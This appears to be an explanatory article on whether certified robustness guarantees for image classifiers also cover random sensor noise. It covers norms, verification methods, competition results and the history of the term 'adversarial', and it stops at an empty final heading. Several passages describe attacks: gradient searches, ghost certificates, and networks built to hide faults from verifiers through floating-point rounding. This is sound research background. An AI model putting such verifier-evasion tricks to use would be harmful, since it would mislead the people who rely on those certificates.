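# Do certified epsilon-ball guarantees cover sensor noise as well as attacks?

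## What does a certificate over an epsilon-ball promise?

Robustness certification is machine-learning research that proves statements about how a trained model behaves when its input changes slightly. It developed around image classifiers, which take in a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. In the early 2010s, researchers found that a change too small to see could flip the label. A certificate proves that no change up to a stated size will flip the label one model gives one picture. Most papers in the field are about attacks, but engineers who put classifiers behind cameras worry about ordinary measurement error, because the hardware never reports exactly the right pixel values. Whether the same certificates cover that error depends on exactly what they guarantee.

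A classifier F is a function from a list of numbers to a class. Most of the classifiers at issue are neural networks, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats as graphs of simple operations. Some nodes multiply their inputs by constants and add up the results. Others apply an activation function such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer gives one score per class, and F returns the class with the largest score.

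### Measuring a perturbation

Take an image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white): (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90). Suppose the model receives (0.23, 0.50, 0.66, 0.90) instead. The perturbation is the difference between the two, (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0), whatever caused it. A norm turns that list into a single size, and three norms are in common use:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, here 0.04.
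- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, here √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- ℓ0 is the number of changed entries, here 2. It is a norm only by custom, since a true norm doubles when the perturbation doubles and a count of pixels does not.

The epsilon-ball around an input contains every input whose distance from it, in the chosen norm, is at most ε. In ℓ∞, the ball is a box, because every pixel can change by up to ε at the same time. In ℓ2, ε limits the combined change across all pixels, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps (the full range of an ordinary image file), ten pixels by 80 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

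A radius therefore means little without its norm. If all four pixels above moved by 0.05, the perturbation would have size 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 0.10 in ℓ2. The gap widens with the number of pixels, because moving d values by ε each gives an ℓ2 length of ε√d. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving each by 2/255, which is hard to see, gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.43.

### The statement and its proof

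Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, write the property down in one line. A model F is ε-locally robust at an input x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

Because the guarantee holds for all x′ in the ball, it covers the worst-case perturbation as well as the harmless ones, regardless of where x′ came from. It applies to only one input x, so a different photograph needs its own proof. It also doesn't refer to the true label. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in their October 2026 tutorial, *Lipschitz Thinking*, that if a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

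A certifier is a program that tries to prove that a model is locally robust for a given x and ε. It is sound if it answers "yes" only where the model is locally robust. A complete certifier backs each "no" with a counterexample, an x′ inside the ball that gets a different label. An incomplete one may answer "no" because it failed to find a proof, so the model could still be robust there. Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In practice, the running time of complete certifiers can increase sharply as the network grows, so much of the field has settled for incomplete methods that are fast enough to use.

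Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be hard to fool yet lack the structure needed to prove it robust. A linear classifier always has an exact certified radius, given by a closed-form formula for the distance to its decision boundary, but that radius may be tiny.

To score a whole model, researchers fix ε and report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at radius ε. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. With an incomplete certifier, it is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, since some inputs without a certificate may still be robust.

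### Pushing a box through the network

One way to a certificate is to feed the network the entire box of inputs at once and keep track of the lowest and highest value that each node can take. Here is a network small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs and two neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6),

and it answers "A" when s = h₁ − h₂ is positive. At x = (0.6, 0.4) the neurons give 0.8 and 0.4, so s = 0.4 and the answer is A.

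If each input can move by up to 0.05, x₁ lies in [0.55, 0.65] and x₂ in [0.35, 0.45]. The smallest h₁ is then 2(0.55) − 0.45 = 0.65 and the largest is 2(0.65) − 0.35 = 0.95. For h₂ the range is [0.30, 0.50]. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The lowest s that these ranges allow is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, which is above zero, and this proves that the answer stays A for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

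At ε = 0.1 the same arithmetic gives h₁ in [0.5, 1.1] and h₂ in [0.2, 0.6], so the lower bound on s is −0.1 and the proof fails. The network is still robust at this radius. With both neurons active, s equals x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.6, whose true minimum over the box is 0.1. The computed bound is lower because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and no single input has both values of x₁. Interval propagation certifies this input up to a radius of 0.08, while the real limit is about 0.13.

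Better verifiers close that gap in two ways. They use linear formulas in the inputs instead of plain intervals, so the two appearances of x₁ partly cancel, and they split the problem into pieces. At ε = 0.1, cutting the range of x₁ into four equal slices lets plain intervals give lower bounds on s of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which are enough to complete the proof. This splitting, called branch and bound, can make an incomplete method complete, but the number of pieces may grow very fast.

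### Limiting how fast the scores can move

Another approach builds the limit into the network. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. Suppose a two-class model decides by the sign of one score f(x), and f is K-Lipschitz. To flip the sign, a perturbation must move the score by at least |f(x)|, so its length must be at least |f(x)|/K. That quotient is the certified radius (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026, *LipNeXt*).

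With more than two classes, the guarantee depends on the margin M, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If a perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖ in ℓ2, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·L‖δ‖, with the √2 arising because one score can fall while the other rises. The prediction therefore stays the same for every perturbation shorter than M/(L√2). With L = 1 and top scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.49. The calculation needs a single run of the network.

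L is hard to determine. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinary network the product is so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Researchers therefore build each layer to have constant 1, typically from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and then train for large margins. A large margin alone is little evidence of robustness. In a comparison by Brau and colleagues on one photograph, an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

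### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier f. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value and finds the class that f returns most often over many such noisy copies. That class is the output of a new, smoothed classifier g, and the certificate applies to g, not f. The method adds this Gaussian noise on top of any noise from the sensor.

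Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the top class A on a noisy copy of x. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The argument is short. Shifting the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The arrangement that costs A the most votes is a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and in that case A's share of the vote falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which is to say as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The formula is one-sided in that it needs an estimate for the top class only and hands the entire remainder, 1 − p_A, to the runner-up. With σ = 0.25, a p_A of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32 and a p_A of 0.99 gives 0.58.

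Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence of 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleading and the stated radius is too large. If the estimate of p_A is sound, the guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, so the 0.1% is not a failure rate across perturbations. Sampling also limits the radius to just under 4σ, even when the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label.

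Smoothing is in effect a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base network. Dividing Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability by that constant gives the same formula.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

The usual alternative to a certificate is to test the model by attacking it. A standard algorithm, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error, and returns it to the ball if it lands outside. Finding one input in the ball that changes the label disproves local robustness. Failing to find one doesn't prove robustness, because a different algorithm or different settings might still succeed.

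Attacks leave an enormous number of images untried. In the 3,072-value photograph from before, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets each value take up to five brightness levels, which allows as many as 5³⁰⁷² different images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. Many defences that withstood the attacks available at the time also failed against later, stronger ones. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and Mangal and colleagues add that it depends on when the test was run. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of such small photographs in ten classes, but none of that accuracy is proven.

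*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a concrete example of this difference. SoundnessBench is a set of test problems whose makers planted counterexamples that gradient attacks have difficulty finding. Someone who relied on attacks could easily pass the networks in these problems as safe.

### What can be certified in 2026

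That competition, held in July 2026 with thirteen tools, is the best public measure of verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

That is 94%, which makes the field look somewhat better than it is. The participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, many of the networks are small, and not all of the problems involve images. The vision transformers (transformers are the design behind current language models) have under 80,000 parameters, and the radius is a single brightness step, 1/255.

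Verified robust accuracy is a less optimistic measure. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one benchmark, trained six image classifiers for it with certification as the goal. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last rows are for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Plain accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Unresolved |
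|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

When epsilon goes from two brightness steps to eight, the standard network loses about 26 points of plain accuracy and nearly half of its verified accuracy. Nobody knows whether the wide or the standard network is more robust at 2/255, because some images are unresolved (last column). The wide network has the lower verified accuracy, but its true score could be anywhere from 60% to 75%, compared with 66% to 73% for the standard network.

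Smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks currently give the best ℓ2 certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). In 2019 smoothing was the only method that worked at all on ImageNet, the standard large photo dataset, where it certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. Hu and colleagues have since trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, raising verified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models, with guarantees that involve no sampling. Standard transformers remain a problem for this approach because their attention layers multiply the input by itself and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

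All of these proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen tools as having at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample, including the winner, which had one. An early-stage tool had the most, 955, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, is not on the list.

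Lipschitz certifiers can overstate the radius because a common way of computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives an L that is too small and therefore a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of one well-known certifier found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set at radius 1.58, although attacks found counterexamples within that distance.

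## Why does the promise hold whatever caused the perturbation?

Local robustness is defined by a model, an input, a norm and a radius, so it doesn't depend on who or what produced x′, how much they knew about the model, or whether they wanted it to fail. Suppose an attacker's program and a cheap camera happen to produce the same altered image. The model receives the same numbers and returns the same label both times. If the altered image lies inside a certified ball around the original, that label is the one the model gives the original.

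The proofs don't use the perturbation's origin either. Interval propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. These bounds are often loose, but they hold for every input in the box, and no step in the calculation depends on how an input got there. An engineer therefore can't request a certificate that covers attacks but excludes sensor noise in the same box.

Some researchers describe the guarantee in terms of noise as well as attacks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write that verification guarantees an unchanged output under a "(possibly adversarial) small perturbation", and they cite sensor noise and uncleaned data as reasons this matters. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the team behind the verifier CORA gives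 "correctly classified images given noisy input" as an example of what its tool checks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) frames its central question around a "bounded noise level". None of these researchers argues for this reading, presumably because it follows directly from the definition.

### From every perturbation to a probability

Much sensor noise is random and has no firm upper limit, so an engineer needs to know what a certificate implies when the perturbation is usually, but not always, inside the ball. Let δ be a random perturbation, and suppose the model has a certificate of radius ε at x. Whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the label stays the same. An event that guarantees another event can't be the more probable of the two, so

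P(F(x + δ) = F(x)) ≥ P(‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

The left side equals the right side plus the probability that δ falls outside the ball but the label stays the same. The bound omits this added probability.

The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian or independent from one pixel to the next, and it may depend on the picture, as photon noise does when it grows with brightness. The origin of the perturbation matters only because it affects how often the perturbation's size exceeds ε. Some sensor errors never exceed it. When a camera rounds each value to the nearest of 256 brightness levels, no value moves by more than 1/510, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 always covers the rounding.

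The two-input network from the previous section shows how conservative the bound can be. Interval propagation certified it at x = (0.6, 0.4) up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.08. If independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03 is added to each input, each stays within 0.08 of its original value with probability 0.992, and both do with probability 0.985, so the answer remains A at least 98.5% of the time. For a network this small, the true figure is easy to work out. The answer changes only if δ₁ − 2δ₂ falls below −0.4, which is six standard deviations below the mean and happens about once in a billion readings. The gap arises partly because the certified radius is smaller than the true one, and partly because most perturbations outside the ball don't change the answer.

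The same step works for any worst-case guarantee, including ones that aren't about classifiers. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies audits that compare each person's prediction with those for the most similar people in the data. Errors in the data can change who counts as most similar. Maity proves that a person's group of neighbours stays the same if every record moves by less than a quarter of the gap between the farthest neighbour and the nearest outsider. So for random measurement noise with any distribution, the probability that the group changes is at most the probability that some record moves at least that far.

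An attack and sensor noise can also occur together. If an attacker adds a and the sensor adds n, the total perturbation is a + n, whose size is at most ‖a‖ + ‖n‖. The certificate covers the combination if the two sizes add up to no more than ε. Because the attack and the noise share this one radius, noise added to an attack of size ε may push the input outside the certified ball.

### An adversary that could be a camera

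The bound above applies to one image. Mangal and colleagues prove a corresponding result for a model's accuracy over all the images it might receive. They write about an adversary, but under their definitions the result also covers noise.

The adversary is any rule that takes a clean input x and returns a probability distribution over perturbations of size at most ε. A perturbed input is x + δ, where x is drawn from the distribution of clean inputs and δ from the distribution the rule assigns to x. A gradient attack is the special case in which the rule assigns probability 1 to a single perturbation. A sensor whose error is random but never larger than ε also fits the definition, even if it is noisier in some scenes than in others.

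The theorem is that verified robust accuracy on the clean distribution is a lower bound on ordinary accuracy under every such rule. The proof begins with the accuracy on perturbed data, which is the probability that F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ), and makes the figure smaller in stages until it reaches verified robust accuracy:

1. Replace the true label of the perturbed input, F*(x + δ), with that of the clean one, F*(x). The theorem assumes that the two are equal, so the figure doesn't change.
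2. Count x as correct only if F(x + δ) = F*(x) for every δ in the ball, instead of averaging over the δ that actually occur. This can only lower the figure.
3. Of the inputs that remain, count only those for which the certifier finds a proof. This can lower the figure again, and what is left is verified robust accuracy.

The standard CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table has a verified robust accuracy of 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Its accuracy on similar photographs is therefore at least about 66% under any noise that never changes a value by more than two brightness steps. This bound is approximate because the 66.04% was measured on a sample. Mangal and colleagues suggest correcting for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images at 95% confidence. If the noise has no upper limit but stays inside the ball with probability 0.99 for every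 image, the 66.04% must also be multiplied by 0.99, giving 65.4% before the sampling correction.

Step 1 assumes that no perturbation within ε changes the true label. This is possible only if inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart. Otherwise their ε-balls overlap, and a picture in the overlap would need two labels. Mangal and colleagues call this property separation and cite evidence that standard datasets have it.

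For sensor noise, the assumption is hardly needed. The correct label is that of the scene in front of the camera, which is F*(x) by definition, so the proof can start from step 2. If two scenes with different labels do lie too close together, the theorem still holds, but the model can't be both correct and robust at both, so at least one drops out of the verified accuracy and the guarantee becomes weaker.

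### A constant answer can be wrong

Verified robust accuracy includes correctness only because test images have labels. Inputs in deployment have no labels, so a certificate can show only that the model's answer is stable. The segmentation work, which deals with models that label every pixel of an image, measures correctness and stability separately. One measure bounds the share of pixels of the relevant class that the model could miss under noise of a given size, which requires the true labels. Another, meant for run time, needs no true labels because it compares the model's output under noise with its output without noise.

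A large certified radius is weak evidence that a label is right. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that smoothed classifiers mislabelled them, with certified radii that could exceed those of the originals. They stress that the certificates remained valid. The model did give one label throughout the region around each altered photograph, but that label was wrong. Noise well beyond ε could in principle move a camera image into such a region too, though only by chance.

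### Where the centre of the ball lies

On a test set, the certifier draws a ball around a recorded image, and the ball contains the noisy versions of that image. A camera in use delivers only a noisy version. The clean image that a perfect sensor would have recorded is unknown, so the certifier can't draw a ball around it.

The solution is to draw the ball around the reading instead. Distance is the same in both directions, so if a reading z lies within ε of the clean input x, then x lies within ε of z. A certificate at z therefore proves that F(x) = F(z), even though nobody knows x. Mangal and colleagues state this as a second theorem, about a model that answers when the certifier succeeds and abstains when it doesn't. They conclude that an answer from such a model has not come from an adversarial example, but the proof uses only the size of the perturbation, so it also shows that camera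 noise of at most ε has not changed the answer.

The reversal needs care when the change is not symmetric. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the example of text. If someone may have inserted words, the certifier has to check deletions, because deleting those words recovers the original. For the norms used here, the set of inputs reachable from a given input is the same as the set of inputs that could have been perturbed into it.

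For example, a model with a single input might answer A below 0.53 and B above it. The clean value is 0.50, and the noise is at most 0.05. A reading of 0.46 gets the answer A and a certificate, because the boundary is 0.07 away. A reading of 0.54 gets the answer B, which differs from the answer for the clean value, but it gets no certificate because the boundary is only 0.01 away. Every certified reading gets the same answer as the clean value, although some readings get no certificate.

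Verified robust accuracy at ε can overestimate how many noisy readings will pass the robustness check, so a deployed system may abstain more often than expected. A reading may already be ε away from the clean input, and the ball around it extends another ε. The clean input must therefore be robust at 2ε to guarantee that every such reading is robust at ε.

With unbounded noise, the error rate among certified answers can be higher than the share of readings that fall outside the ε-ball. Suppose 1% of readings lie more than ε from the clean input. Then at most 1% of all readings can be certified and have a different label from the clean input. If only half of all readings are certified, these errors could make up as much as 2% of the certified readings.

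Checking every reading also takes time. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that randomized smoothing takes about 2,000 runs of the network per input, which they consider wasteful because most inputs are probably clean. Their alternative needs one extra run after the system has chosen a label, but it allows a preset share of future inputs, 5% in their ImageNet experiment, to pass with a changed label. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The 5% is an average over inputs, but the perturbation of each input may still be the worst one in the ball, so this guarantee covers sensor noise for the same reason as the others.

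### Noise that passes through image processing

The radius applies to the numbers that enter the model. Sensor noise arises earlier, and a camera usually brightens, sharpens and compresses an image before the classifier receives it, so the radius must be compared with the perturbation that remains after those steps. If the camera multiplies a dark image by 8, an error of 0.005 in the raw reading becomes 0.04, about ten brightness steps.

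Sharpening can also amplify errors. One common filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours. If every raw value may be off by up to 0.01, the result could be off by as much as 0.09, which happens when the central pixel is off in one direction and all four neighbours in the other. Independent random errors seldom combine this way, but their standard deviation still grows by a factor of √29, or about 5.4. Averaging four pixels instead halves the standard deviation of independent noise.

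If the processing between the sensor and the model never enlarges a difference by more than a factor of K, a certificate of radius ε at the model's input covers sensor errors up to ε/K. For the sharpening filter, K is 9 in ℓ∞, so a radius of two brightness steps at the model's input becomes less than a quarter of a step at the sensor. The alternative is to treat the processing as the first layers of the network and certify the whole chain. This is harder for compression, because rounding can turn a tiny change in the raw data into a sudden jump.

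### The random draws in smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the only method here for which an attacker's knowledge matters. The 99.9% confidence of its sampled certificates assumes that the random draws are independent of the input. Someone who knew the certification program's noise draws in advance could look for an input on which those draws give a misleading result.

Zargarbashi and colleagues require the program to draw fresh noise for each query, after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. The attacker may know the clean input and everything about the model, including its weights. Sensor noise meets this requirement without any precautions, because a camera's electronics have no link to the program's random numbers. The remaining 0.1% chance of error still applies to each certificate separately, so over a million readings, up to about a thousand estimates could be too high, although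 an estimate that is too high need not mean a changed label.

### The model in the proof and the model in the device

A proof applies to one exact set of weights. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the share of test images that could be certified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They tried to certify only 100 images per network, but the spread is so wide that a manufacturer who retrains a model can't assume the new one keeps the old one's protection against noise.

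Even with the same weights, the device computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof, because it rounds after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the effect of this rounding using a certifier that does its own calculations exactly. For each of three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates, where an input within the certified radius got a different label. Their radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in ℓ2, which is too small to be useful. At the radii the networks were meant for, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates occurred at radii of up to 9 × 10⁻³.

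The certificates are less reliable if whoever supplied the weights is malicious. Murray altered the MNIST network so that its internal rounding errors grew about a millionfold while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, and a search disproved 24 of those certificates. For similarly altered networks on two other datasets, the search disproved 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates. It could have missed other false certificates.

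The order of the calculations can matter as much as their precision. In double-precision arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0 because rounding loses the 1, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order inside a network depends on the processor, the software and even the number of images processed at once. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit such differences. One classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others, and none of the verifiers they tried caught every hidden fault. These networks were designed to deceive, so they don't show how often an ordinary model would fail. But the failure needs no perturbation, so a buyer who certifies a network from an untrusted source is exposed to it even if no attacker alters the images and the camera adds no noise.

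Murray's remedy is to require a larger gap between the top scores, one that exceeds the most a perturbation could remove plus a bound on the rounding error anywhere in the ball. On MNIST, this lowers verified robust accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if the engineer first measures the network's rounding errors against a more precise run. The method assumes standard rounding rules, which specialised chips may not follow.

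Checking the program code directly would avoid the gap between the theory and what the device computes, but the tools are not ready. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

### An attacker can aim outside the ball

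An analyst chooses ε, but an attacker can exceed it. Someone who learns that a model has certificates at 2/255 can try 3/255 and search for a perturbation of that size that changes the prediction. The attacker therefore controls P(‖δ‖ ≤ ε). Sensor noise doesn't adapt to the certificate or the decision boundary, and an engineer can measure this probability for a given device and lighting.

Mangal and colleagues report two common complaints about the epsilon-ball as a model of attacks: that real attackers don't keep to small changes, and that few attackers can control every pixel. Neither applies well to camera noise, which alters every pixel at once and, in a good camera under good light, changes each one only slightly.

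## Why is it called adversarial robustness if no adversary is needed?

The name comes from research on how neural networks generalise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the common assumption that a network which recognises a picture will also recognise nearly identical ones. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest perturbation r, measured in ℓ2, that made the network return l on x + r. Finding the exact minimum is usually too hard, so they used a standard optimisation algorithm to approximate it. For every network and image they tried, the algorithm found a perturbation that was hard to see. They named the altered images "adversarial examples".

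"Intriguing properties of neural networks" is about stability and describes no attacker. Szegedy and colleagues compare their search for adversarial examples to hard-negative mining, in which engineers train a model on the examples it gets wrong. They also compute a Lipschitz bound for each main layer of AlexNet, a well-known photo classifier, and note that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist. Lipschitz certificates use the same idea. AlexNet's eight bounds multiply to about 790,000, so even a margin of 10 between the top two scores would certify an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.00001.

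"Adversarial" described the search for perturbations that work against the network's correct answer, and it distinguished these perturbations from random ones. In one experiment, the search found perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel that made a small network misread every test digit. Gaussian noise of the same size gave an error rate of 2.2%, compared with 2% for clean digits.

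### Intent or distance

By 2017, the term had come to imply an attacker. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Ian Goodfellow worked on this post and the 2013 paper. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term and admits that the field has no accepted definition, though he prefers the one based on intent.

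Under that definition, an adversarial example can have a large perturbation or none at all. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag because he expected the bag to confuse a classifier, and the classifier labelled the picture "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example. Failed attempts count too, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

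A definition based on intent is hard to use in an experiment because a program can't measure intent, though it can measure distance. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) write that these inputs are called adversarial "because they are generated by an adversary". But their mathematical formulation looks for the smallest perturbation, in a chosen norm, that changes the label. They also mention that a model may do badly simply because someone has switched to a different camera. In their account, an attacker deliberately exploits a weakness that non-malicious changes can also expose.

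In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 talk about testing defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner put the two definitions of an adversarial example on one slide. The first is "Inputs specifically crafted to fool a neural network", which they call correct but hard to formalise. The second is an input x′ that is less than ε away from a given input x and that the model misclassifies. They call this definition easy to formalise but incomplete, and draw it as a small region inside the first.

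That drawing is wrong for sensor noise. A noisy photograph that the model misclassifies can lie within ε of the clean one even though nobody crafted it, so it meets the second definition but not the first. The word "find" in the slide's "given x, find an x′" obscures this, because an attacker's program searches for such an image but a camera can produce one without searching.

The distance definition became standard in experiments because it lets other researchers check a claim. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose developers claimed, without proof, that they could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. They broke six completely and one partly, which would have been difficult if the developers had claimed only that the defences resisted "crafted" inputs.

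Researchers still use the language of attacks alongside mathematical descriptions based on distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces an adversarial example as the result of a "well-crafted, small perturbation" meant to cause an error, then describes it mathematically by its small distance from the original. Mangal and colleagues also write of "carefully crafted" inputs, but their definition of local robustness doesn't require inputs to be crafted, and they describe certification itself as "adversary-free".

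### One noisy digit, several verdicts

Goodfellow's lecture includes a handwritten 4 with random noise on all 784 pixels. No pixel changes by more than 0.3, and the ℓ2 length of the noise is 4.8. Suppose a classifier reads the clean digit correctly. Whether the noisy version is an adversarial example depends on the definition, the norm and the radius:

| Source of the noise and the model's answer | By intent | By distance, 0.3 in ℓ∞ | By distance, 2 in ℓ2 |
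|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, answer 9 | No | Yes | No |
| Attacker, answer 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacker, answer 4 | Yes | No | No |

The pixels are identical in every row of the table. The intent column depends on who made the noise, while the distance columns depend on the model's answer and how far the noisy image is from the original.

Raising the ℓ2 radius to 4.8 would include the noisy digit in the ball, but also digits of other classes. Goodfellow excluded the 1s, many of which look like 7s, and still found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in ℓ2. A model that classifies both correctly can't have a certificate of radius 4.8 at either. In ℓ∞, the closest pair from different classes was 0.76 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 don't overlap. An ℓ∞ certificate could therefore cover this noise around both digits in that pair, whether a sensor or an attacker caused it.

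### Photographs that nobody altered

The word "adversarial" is also used for images with no perturbation. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photographs of 200 kinds of object, mostly from public websites, and discarded every one that a common classifier, ResNet-50, labelled correctly. People then selected clear, unambiguous pictures from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the first filter and 80 at the end. The finished set has 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, labels about 2% of them correctly, compared with 90% or more for ordinary classifiers on the usual photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%.

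"Natural Adversarial Examples" quotes the definition of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker intentionally designs to fool a model, and adds that someone may also select real images adversarially. "Adversarial" here describes how the images were filtered, keeping those that a model misclassified. An engineer can learn little about these failures from an ε-ball certificate, because a photo of a dragonfly that the model classifies as a banana isn't a slightly altered copy of another picture.

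Other researchers use almost the same phrase differently. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines natural adversarial examples as all realistic images that a model misclassifies, which makes the term a synonym for errors. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) uses the term more narrowly, for natural images that the model gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible change.

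This narrower meaning is useful for sensor noise. If a camera's error pushes a picture just across a decision boundary, the recorded image is misclassified, and a tiny correction would make the classification right. A certifier that checks each reading would not certify that image at any radius at least as large as the correction.

### The case against calling it security

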